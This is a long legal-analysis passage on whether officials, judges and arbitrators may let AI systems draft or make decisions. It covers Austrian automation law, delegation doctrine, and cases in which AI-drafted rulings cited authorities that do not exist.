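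The government accepts a forecast in place of foresight. The authority must have enough information to make a well-founded prediction of the system's results, given what is currently known about explaining such models. It must know what data the model learned from and test the system before using it. As a rule, the system may not keep changing how it reaches its results, and if the authority updates it for a new law, an official must approve it again after another test. The notes give as one reason for this reading that authorities could hardly ever use machine learning if traceability required more.

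Suppose a municipality tests a model on 1,000 old grant applications and finds 980 of its results correct. If new applications resemble the old ones, it can expect one or two wrong decisions among a day's eighty, which helps it decide whether to use the system. The official who approved multiplying 200 euros by the number of children willed every result, including the harsh ones. But an official who approves a model with a 2% error rate has accepted that some applicants will be wrongly refused, without knowing which ones, and it is hard to say that the authority willed those refusals.

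In the government's favour, authorities have never been able to foresee what their human staff will decide. They instruct and supervise officials, correct them and sometimes remove them. If determining influence means that kind of control, an authority can have something like it over a language model, which it can instruct, test, check and switch off. The 1987 wording allows this reading, because the court asked whether the authority could influence the process, not whether it could predict each result. The comparison is weaker for an individual decision. An official who decides is an organ of the authority and has reached a conclusion, so there is a human act to attribute to the authority. Without that official, attribution would have to rest on the authority's general control alone.

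It also matters which part of the work the model does. If a grant requires two years' residence in the municipality, a fixed program can compare a date in the population register with today's date. A language model might instead read the applicant's letters and decide whether eight months spent caring for a parent elsewhere interrupted the residence. Such a model resembles the operators in the 1980 case more than it resembles the program. The court accepted the operators because the rules fully determined what they had to enter, but no rule determines how to read the letters. Having a fixed program do the final calculation would not change this, because the model would already have made the judgment that decides the claim.

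The notes also require that the authority be able to trace the training data, and give real data from the field in question as an example. A rented general-purpose model meets neither this condition nor Carullo's demand for full control of that data. Applied strictly, the requirement would limit section 18a to fixed programs and models trained for a specific task. If courts accept "sufficient" traceability for a rented model because of good test results, the first safeguard will add little to the second.

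An authority can therefore have determining influence over a language model only in the weaker sense that it controls the process. That control may be enough to attribute the output to the authority, but it does not guarantee that anyone judged the case. The attribution is least convincing where the model has to interpret evidence.

Germany avoids part of the problem by limiting which cases can be automated. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, a rule of 2017, allows automation only where another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment in applying the law. The Austrian notes do not exclude discretion from the outset, and they cite scholars who would let an authority automate its discretion after setting out in a regulation or internal instruction how it will use it. That is a reasonable extension for a fixed program, since officials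 weigh the considerations in advance. For a language model, the German limit is less effective than it appears, because a model can misread a payslip even where the law allows only one correct answer. Section 24 of the German act provides a partial remedy by requiring an authority that uses automatic systems to take account of significant facts which the person has stated and which the automatic process would not have picked up.

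### The dispute over the law

The government says it wants to automate only mass decisions. State Secretary Alexander Pröll, who is responsible for digitalisation, told the constitutional committee that these could include grant applications of the same type, but not individual building permits, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). A ministry official added that AI would never weigh evidence. If authorities keep to these limits, most of the difficulties with language models will not arise. But the bill contains neither limit. It requires that a matter be suitable and leaves the rest to regulations.

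The critics are most troubled by who could choose what to automate. epicenter.works points out that this power could fall to a federal minister, a state government or any of roughly 2,092 municipalities, many of which can hardly assess the technology. The law does not exclude asylum or social assistance from automation. The Freedom Party (FPÖ) and the Greens both voted against the law, partly because they wanted parliament to make that choice. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that Veit Dengler, a member of the National Council without a party group, asked for a line between automation by machine learning and generative AI. Dengler's line would exclude language models, but the line that follows from the old rulings would also exclude other machine-learning systems, because an authority cannot settle their results in advance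 either.

epicenter.works also argues that the four safeguards are standard measures for any public computer system, and that they sidestep the question of determining influence. That is fair to the list as written, which does not say how traceable a system has to be or how many errors a test may reveal. The Austrian bar association made a similar complaint about an earlier draft in ÖRAK's *Stellungnahme* (2026). The notes do more than the critics allow, since they ban systems that keep changing themselves and demand a new test after each update. But notes do not bind a court in the way that a statute does.

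The argument that AI is too unreliable for full automation has more mixed support. Kneidinger and Lohninger cite error rates of 17% to 33% for specialised legal AI tools, but those figures come from tests that Stanford researchers ran in 2024 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In July 2026, a British Upper Tribunal judge found that the Home Office had refused an asylum claim by citing a policy document that appears never to have existed. The judge suspected that an AI system had invented it. epicenter.works uses the case to argue against full automation, but the Home Office says that humans decide asylum claims. If the judge's suspicion is right, the case counts at least as much against the belief that a human who makes the final decision will catch such errors.

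Both sides agree that the right to object within two weeks matters, but they disagree about how much it protects applicants. epicenter.works says that two weeks is too short when errors are hard to see. This argument has limited force for outright refusals, because an objection needs no reasons and a refused applicant has every incentive to file one. It has more force for someone who receives a grant of 3,000 euros and does not know that the right amount was 4,000. The bar association did not oppose this remedy in principle when it commented on the earlier draft.

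Once the time for objections has passed, and until two months after the decision, the authority can revoke or alter a fully automated decision on its own initiative, even to the person's disadvantage. It need not establish that the decision was wrong. The notes compare this power to an emergency brake for faults that may have affected many cases at once. The authority must protect acquired rights as far as possible, but the bar association asks what happens to someone who has already spent the money in good faith. By contrast, when a program has malfunctioned, section 495B of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister substitute a new decision only if it is more favourable to the applicant.

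The bar association's most basic objection is that the draft attributed fully automated decisions only to "the authority". It accepts that a decision may go out without a human's approval, but insists that a human must bear the final responsibility for it. Austrian state liability depends on fault, which courts have so far looked for in the conduct of officials. If no official decided the case, a court would have to look for fault in the people who chose the system, tested it or failed to stop it. Each of them may have acted reasonably, and the applicant may still have received a refusal that no competent official would have signed after reading the file.

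## What a decision-maker may delegate, and to whom

Austria's legislature has allowed authorities to leave some decisions to a machine, but most officials who sign AI drafts have no such permission. The law gave them or their office the power to decide, and an applicant can argue that they passed that power to the system that wrote the draft. If the applicant is right, a court can annul the decision even though a competent official signed it.

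### Delegation, assistance, advice and agency

Delegation is the transfer of a power to decide. Suppose a statute lets a city's licensing board grant taxi licences to people of good character. If the board tells its secretary to decide all applications from now on, it has delegated its power. If the secretary only collects criminal records and checks that the forms are complete, the secretary is assisting the board. A secretary who reads the files and recommends refusals is giving advice, which the board can reject.

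An agent acts for another person and can bind that person. A friend who sells a house for an owner abroad is an agent, and also has a power to decide if the owner left the price to the friend. When the owner has already fixed the buyer and the price, the friend still binds the owner by making the sale but decides nothing.

Taking advice on a decision and delegating it can look identical on paper. If a taxi licensing board adopts all of its secretary's recommendations without opening a file, they still count as advice under its rules, but in practice the secretary decides who gets a licence.

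### The presumption against passing a power on

Common-law courts start from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate cannot delegate). The licensing board counts as a delegate because its power comes from the legislature. The legislature presumably chose the board for a reason, such as its expertise, and that choice would be pointless if the board could hand the work to anyone. The idea also has roots in private law, and CEI, a free-market think tank, argued in a brief to the US Supreme Court that the American Constitution took the ban from the law of agency.

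In Canada the maxim is a presumption. According to Torkin Manes' *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a law firm's commentary, it applies to discretionary, legislative and adjudicative decisions, but not to purely administrative work that calls for no significant independent judgment. This is because who decides matters only where competent people might reach different results. Two board members may disagree about whether an old conviction for theft shows bad character, but two clerks adding the same column of figures should get the same total.

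A statute can rebut the presumption against delegation expressly or by implication. In England, for example, council staff decide most planning applications because section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council arrange for a committee or an officer to exercise its functions, though the section does not mention software. Even where a statute permits delegation, Canadian courts ask whether the delegate has standards to follow, since a delegate with unlimited discretion would in effect replace the body the legislature chose.

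The presumption therefore depends on the kind of work, regardless of whether a person or a machine does it. An AI system that finds the right page of a local plan is doing clerical work, but one that concludes that an extension would take too much light from the neighbours is doing part of what the council must do itself or delegate to an officer.

### The minister's officials

British ministers could not work under a strict version of this rule. Statutes give thousands of powers to "the Secretary of State", who personally uses very few of them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official had taken the decision. Lord Greene upheld the requisition, holding that ministers' powers are normally exercised under their authority "by responsible officials of the department" (quoted in Landmark Chambers, *The Gerry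 Adams judgment*). As the barristers' chambers FTB (2020) explained, he thought that ministers had too many functions to attend to personally, and that public business would stop if officials could not act for them.

Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision is the minister's own, much as an official's act is the state's own in organ theory, so strictly speaking the minister does not delegate anything. Parliament can still require a minister to act in person. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the law on detention without trial in Northern Ireland had required the Secretary of State to consider each order personally. A junior minister had considered the order against Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, so Adams's detention was unlawful and the court quashed his convictions for trying to escape from it.

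The difficulty with letting an AI system take the official's place lies in the words "responsible officials". Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, quotes a later formula under which the minister may act through a member of the department "for whom he accepts responsibility". A minister could announce that he accepts responsibility for a language model, but when he accepts responsibility for an official, the official remains responsible too. The official has duties, can refuse an unlawful instruction, and may lose the job for deciding cases carelessly. A parliamentary committee can also ask the official what happened. Software has no duties to breach, so the minister would be accepting responsibility for something that has no responsibility of its own. Software also cannot hold a legal power, but that is no obstacle here because a Carltona official does not receive one either. Lack of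 control is not a decisive objection, since a department can instruct a system, restrict it and switch it off.

Lord Greene's practical reason is also weaker for a draft that awaits a signature. He excused ministers from deciding everything themselves because trained officials would decide for them. If the official in turn leaves the decision to a system, nobody covered by the principle has considered the case. Officials may well be as overburdened now as ministers were in 1943, but the remedy for that is legislation. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, has a new project on automated decisions in the public sector.

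### Delegation to outsiders

European Union law restricts how the institutions named in the treaties may delegate powers to outside bodies. The leading case, *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), arose from a scheme that made steel producers share the extra cost of imported scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of today's Commission, left two bodies set up under Belgian private law to run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested the sum the High Authority demanded, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand.

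The Court held that an institution cannot delegate more power than it has, or free the delegate from duties that bind the institution, such as the duty to give reasons. The delegation must be express and cover only clearly defined executive powers, so that a court can check their use against objective criteria. In the Court's view, delegating a wide discretion actually transfers responsibility, because the delegate's choices replace the institution's. In 2014 the Court applied these limits more generously when it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain trades in emergencies, but it still relied on the detailed conditions in the legislation.

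The High Authority itself issued the demand to Meroni, just as a human signs an AI-drafted refusal. But it told the Court that it adopted the private bodies' figures and could not add anything to them, and the Court concluded that the High Authority had in fact delegated the power. *Meroni* does not govern a municipality that uses an AI tool under national law, but its distinction is still useful there. A court can check a result against a formula that multiplies a rate by the number of children, but it may have nothing to check against when a model weighs light against living space.

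American federal law treats delegation to an agency's own staff differently from delegation to outsiders. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, recalls finding the earlier cases "a confusing mess" as a young law clerk. The D.C. Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, clarified the law in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC*. A statute required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of their networks the established telephone companies had to share with competitors. The FCC made a provisional nationwide finding and told state commissions to determine the exceptions market by market.

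The court held that this was unlawful. An agency may presumably delegate to its subordinates unless Congress intended otherwise. It may not delegate to an outside body, whether private or governmental, without positive evidence that Congress allowed it. The agency clearly remains accountable when a subordinate decides. An outsider's involvement makes it harder for the public to know whom to blame, and the outsider may also pursue its own aims.

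The FCC cited cases in which agencies had relied on outsiders, and the court explained why those agencies had kept their power to decide. One agency gave permits to drive on a protected beach only to people who had a permit from the neighbouring town. Another paid a contractor to survey treatment centres, then decided for itself which to certify. An agency may also take advice if it makes the final decision. But it may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice, and vaguely claiming to have the last word does not make the delegation lawful.

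A rented language model is neither a subordinate nor an outside body in the judges' sense. The worry about divergent aims still applies, because the company that trained the model shaped how it weighs considerations. Blurred accountability is less of a worry, since the agency cannot blame a state commission, though it can still blame the supplier.

### When the agency always approves

The U.S. Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* is more favourable to signers. Telephone and internet carriers pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter a private non-profit company adds up the carriers' expected revenues and estimates what the programmes will cost. The FCC uses these projections to set the percentage that carriers must pay. The challengers argued that the company was really setting the charge, because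 the FCC almost always accepted its figures.

The Court relied on two coal cases. In 1936 it had struck down a statute that let some coal producers fix wages and hours for the others. In 1940 it upheld a later law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices that an agency could approve, reject or change. The fund's administrator resembled those boards, since the FCC appoints its directors, approves its budget and can review anything it does from scratch. The Court found it enough that the administrator's recommendations could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

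The Court also doubted that a high approval rate proves inattention. Former commissioners had explained that the company shares its projections with the FCC informally before submitting them, so the two may settle disagreements privately. Or the company's task may be so narrow that there is little to disagree about.

Under the FCC's rules, the percentage is "deemed approved" if the agency makes no change within 14 days of publishing it. The Reason Foundation's brief to the Court, *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, raised another objection, that the company's projections therefore take effect automatically when the FCC does nothing. The Court answered that the FCC has already reviewed the projections, set the percentage and published it before the 14 days start, so the period only gives it a chance to change its mind. This answer would not help a municipality whose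 system sends out each refusal unless an officer objects within an hour, because nobody there has approved the refusal beforehand.

The Court ruled on whether the Constitution forbade the arrangement. A statute that tells a particular official to decide can require more than a say-so, as the statute did in the D.C. Circuit's case. The ruling therefore might not protect a housing officer who approves all eighty drafts unread, even though the officer's click is a say-so. The private company also worked under rules that forbade it to make policy and required it to ask the FCC whenever a rule was unclear. An AI agent can interpret an unclear rule itself while drafting, and the officer may never learn that the rule was unclear.

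### The arbitrator who cited cases that do not exist

The Quebec Superior Court accepted the objection to delegation and set aside an AI-drafted arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). This appears to be the first time a state court has set aside such an award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults, signed agreements with a public health centre in Montreal in August 2019 but received its first resident only in July 2022. It claimed about $1,225,000 for beds it said it had kept available in the meantime. A national agreement required providers to give written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The health centre gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, sent the notice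 in August 2024.

The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as late. In November, just inside the three-month limit, ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award. They could not appeal, and Quebec law forbids courts from re-examining the merits of an award.

They first argued that the 90-day deadline unlawfully shortened the three years the law allows for contract claims. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A mistake of law would not have been a ground for annulment anyway, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction case.

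They also argued that the arbitrator had used AI and so had not followed the agreed procedure. In his reasoning he had relied on a scholarly article, three court judgments and an arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The judgments did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The reference for the arbitral award resembled that of a real decision about a 30-day limit. The arbitrator had cited that limit as an example of one set by contract, but it came from the Labour Code. He had no other authority for his conclusions.

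The health authority objected that no expert had testified to the use of AI. Sheehan considered the citations enough to prove it on the balance of probabilities. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

### Why the arbitrator had to write the award

Sheehan gave several reasons why arbitrators must not delegate the writing of an award to third parties. Parties to an arbitration, unlike litigants in an ordinary court, choose who will decide their case, and they are entitled to that person's decision. Writing also tests a decision, and Sheehan quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that people with a judicial function often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to give reasons for it. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations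 secret so that the award reflects only their own opinion. Finally, the public would lose confidence in arbitration if arbitrators let others write for them.

The point about writing is the strongest, because it explains how even a competent draft can do harm, by sparing the arbitrator that test. The secrecy argument depends on which tool the arbitrator uses. Sheehan assumed that an AI system stores what users enter and may reveal it to others. That is a real danger with some services, but an arbitrator can avoid it by using a system that keeps no data. He also described AI as following a rigid, programmed logic that cannot accommodate discretion. That description fits the benefit calculators of the 1980s better than a language model, which has the opposite fault of producing a plausible exercise of discretion on request.

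Sheehan allowed arbitrators to use researchers, clerks and translators and to consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the writing. He cited the Canadian Judicial Council as clearly prohibiting judges from delegating the drafting of a decision to AI. But the passage he quoted prohibits judges from delegating their power to decide, including to a computer program, and does not mention drafting. The two prohibitions are the same only if whoever writes the reasons also decides the case.

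Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. The administrative lawyer Sara Blake, in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (2026), reads it as barring decision-makers from delegating the writing of reasons to anyone, including an AI system, though she notes that the court left room for using AI in insignificant parts. Wolters Kluwer's commentary holds that AI drafting alone would not have justified annulling the award if the arbitrator had checked the authorities. The commentary's reading fits the result better. Sheehan considered his conclusion inevitable because every authority was fictitious, and he added that not every award written with AI as a drafting tool should be annulled. A court must weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the outcome.

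The judgment is less convincing on the outcome. Sheehan thought that checking the citations might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. But Sheehan had just referred to a genuine Court of Appeal ruling that supported much the same conclusion, so an arbitrator who had done the research might have dismissed the claim on better authority. Even so, the parties had lost the chance to persuade the person they chose, and another arbitrator had apparently reached a different result on the same question.

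### Can software be a delegate?

The argument that AI drafting is unlawful delegation can be applied to the housing officer. The law gives the officer the power to decide on grants, and no statute lets the officer delegate it. Deciding means judging whether the evidence shows that the applicant is eligible. The AI agent made that judgment and chose the reasons, and the officer approved both without forming a view. The agent's judgment therefore settled the application, so the officer unlawfully delegated the power to decide.

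The last step is the weakest, because delegating a power means giving it to somebody, and software can't hold legal powers under current law. It can't owe the applicant a fair hearing or be held accountable for refusing one. A licensing board that settles a hard case by tossing a coin behaves disgracefully, but it doesn't delegate its power to the coin.

One reply is that an unlawful delegate never acquires a legal power. When a board that is not permitted to delegate tells its secretary to decide, the delegation is void and the secretary gains no authority. Courts still call it delegation, because someone other than the board has decided the matter. If a person can be a delegate without obtaining any power, it is hard to see why software should be excluded because it cannot hold one. An applicant who was entitled to the board's judgment and did not get it is no better off because a different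 statute could have given the secretary the power.

A system that reads the file, applies the rules and writes reasons does the secretary's work, so the coin is also a poor comparison for it. It creates the danger that the rule against delegation exists to prevent, and in this looser sense an official can delegate to software. But the word "delegate" wrongly suggests that there is a second decision-maker whom the applicant could question.

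The company that supplies the model seems an unlikely delegate. It can hold powers, and its choices in training affect the drafts, but it has usually never heard of the applicant and has decided nothing about the grant. A claim of improper delegation would be more plausible if the supplier had written instructions on how to treat borderline cases and the authority had accepted them without examining them, because the supplier would then have made a policy that the authority was supposed to make.

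### The charge of abdication

A decision-maker abdicates by failing to use a power that he or she still holds. Nobody else has to receive the power, so the charge applies whether the decision-maker relied on a coin, a secretary or a language model. Sheehan used both words, but the abdication he described was a failure to review the result. This is hard to reconcile with his view that an arbitrator must write the award personally. If the fault was the missing review, the arbitrator could have issued a valid award by checking the same AI draft, which a requirement of personal writing would not allow.

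Abdication is usually a better objection to an AI-drafted decision than improper delegation, because abdication depends on what the signer did with the draft. An officer who checks the decisive figure before approving a refusal has used the power, even if the system wrote every word, but one who only glances at the name has not. A ban on delegated drafting would rule out both refusals, along with many letters that staff have written for their superiors.

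The difficulty is proving who made the decision. Sheehan distinguished two Canadian immigration cases because the evidence in them showed that an officer had. *Decisions made by AI* (Falco, 2025) describes one of these cases, in which an applicant for a work permit complained that the officer had used a program called Chinook. The Federal Court held that any use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. Sheehan pointed to the immigration department's statement that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool that presents information and does not assess applications.

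In the Quebec case, the fictitious citations were the evidence. A more accurate system might have drafted the same dismissal but cited the Court of Appeal's real ruling on notice requirements. The arbitrator could then have signed the award without reading it, and ARIHQ would have had almost no way to show that he hadn't read it.

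## Adopting a text that someone else wrote

An official adopts a draft by reviewing and approving it, which turns another writer's text into the official's own decision. The question of how much review this takes is older than language models, because ministers, judges and arbitrators have long had staff to write for them. American and Canadian courts have held that the signer must think about the case, but they rarely allow anyone to investigate whether the signer did.

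### The Secretary of Agriculture and the stockyards

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order that capped what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The agents brought fifty suits against it. They alleged that the Secretary had read neither the evidence nor their written arguments, and had missed the oral argument, which an acting secretary heard. They said he knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

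In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes held that the agents were entitled to prove this and, if they did, to have the order set aside. The statute required a full hearing, and "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary had to appraise the evidence himself, but he did not have to attend the hearing. An examiner could take the testimony, competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, and the argument could be in writing. In this case, the acting secretary had heard the argument, but the Secretary had made the order. Hughes distinguished this from a problem of delegation, which would have arisen if the acting secretary had also made the order.

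Hughes explained that courts treated the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive because they assumed he had studied the evidence and drawn his conclusions from it. An officer who never looked at the evidence was not entitled to that deference. The reasoning fits any authority whose findings courts are reluctant to reopen. But Hughes was interpreting a statute that required something close to a trial, and he contrasted it with ordinary executive action, so the rule may not cover a housing officer who decides from written documents alone.

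The order stated that it followed "careful consideration of the entire record". The Court refused to treat that statement as conclusive, because an official could then satisfy the statute just by claiming to have satisfied it. By the same reasoning, if an officer ticks a box to confirm that they reviewed an AI draft, the tick would not settle whether they did.

### Why nobody may ask the official

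The government had warned the Court in 1936 against letting disappointed parties make officials testify about how carefully they had thought. It argued that the law's presumption that officials are conscientious, and their full legal responsibility for what they sign, were enough. The Court ruled against the government then but accepted most of its argument five years later.

The case first returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). By then it was known that the Secretary had skimmed the testimony and conferred with the subordinates who prepared his findings. The Court voided the order because the agents had had no fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them, not because the Secretary had read too little. In 1939 he set new rates for the years in dispute. These rates would determine who received more than half a million dollars held by the trial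 court. That court let the agents' lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted.

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary of Agriculture "should never have been subjected to this examination" about how he reached his decision. Nobody may question judges in this way, and officials who decide similar cases deserve the same respect. Courts assume that both are "men of conscience and intellectual discipline". In 1971 the Court allowed an exception for a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, which is hard to make for someone who has only a letter of refusal.

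The official therefore has a duty to consider the evidence, but the people whom the duty protects usually can't prove a breach. There are decent reasons for this. If every losing party could make the decision-maker testify, officials would spend much of their time defending past decisions. The presumption was also a fair guess about behaviour when staff needed a day to draft each decision, because they could not send their chief eighty drafts in one morning. An AI agent can, so the guess is now less reliable. Frankfurter's argument about respect between courts and agencies is unaffected, because it does not depend on the number of drafts.

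Computer logs might provide evidence without anyone questioning the officer. If a log shows that an officer approved a refusal eleven seconds after opening it, nobody has to ask what the officer was thinking. But Frankfurter objected even to questions about "the manner and extent" of the Secretary's study of the record, and a log contains that same information, so an American court could either accept the log as evidence or refuse it.

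In Britain, a man named Elsbury noticed that letters from HMRC, the tax authority, rejecting claims for research tax credits were suspiciously uniform. He used freedom of information law to ask whether AI was involved, and HMRC would neither confirm nor deny it. A tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it had used AI in those decisions (Craggs, 2025, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*). Even if HMRC confirmed that it had, this would not show whether an official had considered each claim.

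### 321 paragraphs out of 368

Canadian courts apply a similar presumption to judges. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth, and he and his mother sued a hospital, a nurse and three doctors. After a 30-day trial, Justice Groves found all five liable and awarded $4 million. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons (87%) almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions, without attribution. He wrote 40 himself, and the other seven mixed copied text with his own.

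British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because it was not satisfied that Groves had considered the case independently. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013). It presumed that a judge acts with integrity and impartiality. Copying overcomes this presumption only if it would convince a reasonable, well-informed observer that the judge never really considered the case. Mondaq's *Please don't copy this reasoning* lists relevant factors, including the complexity of the case, what the judge copied and how much, and the role of the copied passages in the reasons as a whole.

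The court found signs that Groves had thought about the case. He rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, stated his final conclusions in his own words and changed the amount of damages. Departures from the source are probably the best evidence of adoption that a finished text can contain. They are less help with AI drafts that are usually right. If an officer changes nothing in eighty correct drafts, the letters will be identical whether the officer checked all of them or none.

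The Supreme Court went on to clear four of the five defendants, mainly because the evidence did not show that their conduct had caused the injury. Groves had wrongly found them liable, and each of these errors favoured the side whose text he had copied. A judge who wrote every word could have made the same errors, and the court corrected them as ordinary mistakes. It could do this because it was able to review the substance of the case. Parties to an arbitration usually cannot appeal on the substance, and few people who are refused a small grant will appeal.

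Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, argues that an AI-assisted judgment would probably fail the *Cojocaru* test, because the judge would have decided on the AI's input instead of the evidence. That conclusion seems hasty, because the test requires something that would convince an observer that the judge did not think, and a competent draft with genuine citations does not do that. It is also unclear that an AI draft is a worse source than a party's submissions, which lawyers write to win. However, Groves could compare the plaintiffs' submissions with the defendants', while a judge who uses an AI draft usually has no competing text to compare it with.

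### The Yukos assistant

In one of the largest arbitrations ever, a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia in 2014 to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, partly because the tribunal's assistant, Martin Valasek, had billed more hours than any of the three arbitrators. Russia hired a linguist, who concluded that Valasek had written most of several central chapters.

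In 2020, the Hague Court of Appeal was willing to assume that Valasek had written a substantial part of the awards, but still rejected the complaint. The court reasoned that arbitrators may let an assistant draft if they make the decisions themselves and accept responsibility for the text, and nothing showed that Valasek had decided anything. The Dutch Supreme Court left this part of the ruling in place in 2021. Justice Sheehan's view in the Quebec arbitration case, that arbitrators must not let third parties write their awards, would have led to the opposite result if taken literally.

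### A human decision with a mechanical signature

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink. In 2005 the US Justice Department advised that a president who has decided to approve a bill may sign it by telling a subordinate to affix the signature. Barack Obama did this by autopen in 2011, when he was in France and an extension of the Patriot Act had to become law before midnight in Washington. Obama had made the decision, although a machine made the signature. The reverse can happen when a housing officer approves refusals without reading them, because the officer personally makes every click but may not decide anything.

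A signature is therefore only evidence that someone decided, and people can dispute that evidence. In 2025 Donald Trump claimed that Joe Biden's autopen pardons were void because Biden had not known about them. Biden replied that he had made every clemency decision, though for large groups he had approved the criteria rather than each name. If the criteria settled who qualified, he was like an Austrian official who approves a fixed-rule program in advance. If aides had to judge who met the criteria, the aides made part of the decision.

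### Judges who used AI

In August 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, decided which documents HMRC had to give to eleven taxpayers. About £15 million was at stake in the underlying appeals. McNall ended his ruling, the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), with an account of how he had used AI. He said he had used it mainly to summarise the documents, had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, and had done no legal research with it. He thought the case was suitable for AI because everything was in writing and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

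McNall applied a standard from a recent Upper Tribunal ruling, under which a fair reading must make clear that judges have "brought their own independent judgment to bear". He described the weighing of arguments and the framing of the order as "entirely mine". The American court refused in 1936 to treat that kind of statement as conclusive on its own.

The order he made is better evidence, because a summary of what each side wanted would not have produced it. The taxpayers wanted five categories of documents, and HMRC argued that it had already searched enough. McNall ordered a further search in two categories, narrowed two others and refused the fifth. He also ordered HMRC to disclose documents that hurt its own case, which the tribunal's usual rules do not require. He called this a middle course. By disclosing his use of AI, he also let the parties check his account of their arguments against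 what they had written. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the UK. By McNall's account, though, the AI drafted summaries and not the reasons.

An appeal court in Esquel, in Argentine Patagonia, discovered by accident that a judge had used AI. His written judgment convicting a man of robbery still contained a chatbot's line offering a revised passage ready to copy and paste. In October 2025 the court annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge, because it could not tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own. Under *Cojocaru*, that doubt alone would not have been enough to annul the conviction. But the leftover line was also evidence that the judge had not read the final text carefully, since a careful reader would have deleted it.

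In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported a similar incident in Quebec, where a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. The province's courts, from the municipal level up to the Court of Appeal, responded with joint guidelines, which they had adopted by early September. As Lee summarises them, judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons, and they can't blame the tool for an error.

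The courts did not oppose the technology in general. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 22 volunteer judges tried AI agents in their work from December 2025 to March 2026. According to the Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the guidelines are meant to apply particularly while judges have no authorised, secure tool of their own. The lack of such a tool would justify keeping confidential drafts away from commercial services, but not the ban on using AI to draft reasons, which rests on the view that judging belongs exclusively to judges.

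A Canadian judge can copy 321 paragraphs from a litigant and the judgment can still stand, although guidelines in Quebec bar judges from taking even one paragraph of reasoning from a machine. These rules are compatible because the first concerns the validity of a judgment and the second concerns the conduct of a judge. The Supreme Court also advised judges to explain their conclusions in their own words, but held that failing to follow good practice does not by itself justify overturning a decision. A Quebec judge who ignores the guidelines might therefore commit a professional lapse and still produce a valid judgment. Lee points out that judges need not disclose their use of AI, which leaves false citations as the only reliable sign of it.

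### Texts that nobody had adopted

Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July 2025 that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases it did not contain, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. In a letter written for a Senate committee chairman, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" and that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

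On that account, Wingate had never adopted the text, but it was the court's order for three days, until a corrected version replaced it. It is unclear from the letter who released the draft or whether Wingate had read it. He maintained that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the outcome. That is hard for outsiders to assess, because in an unreviewed draft the clerk and the tool produce the reasoning as much as they produce the list of parties.

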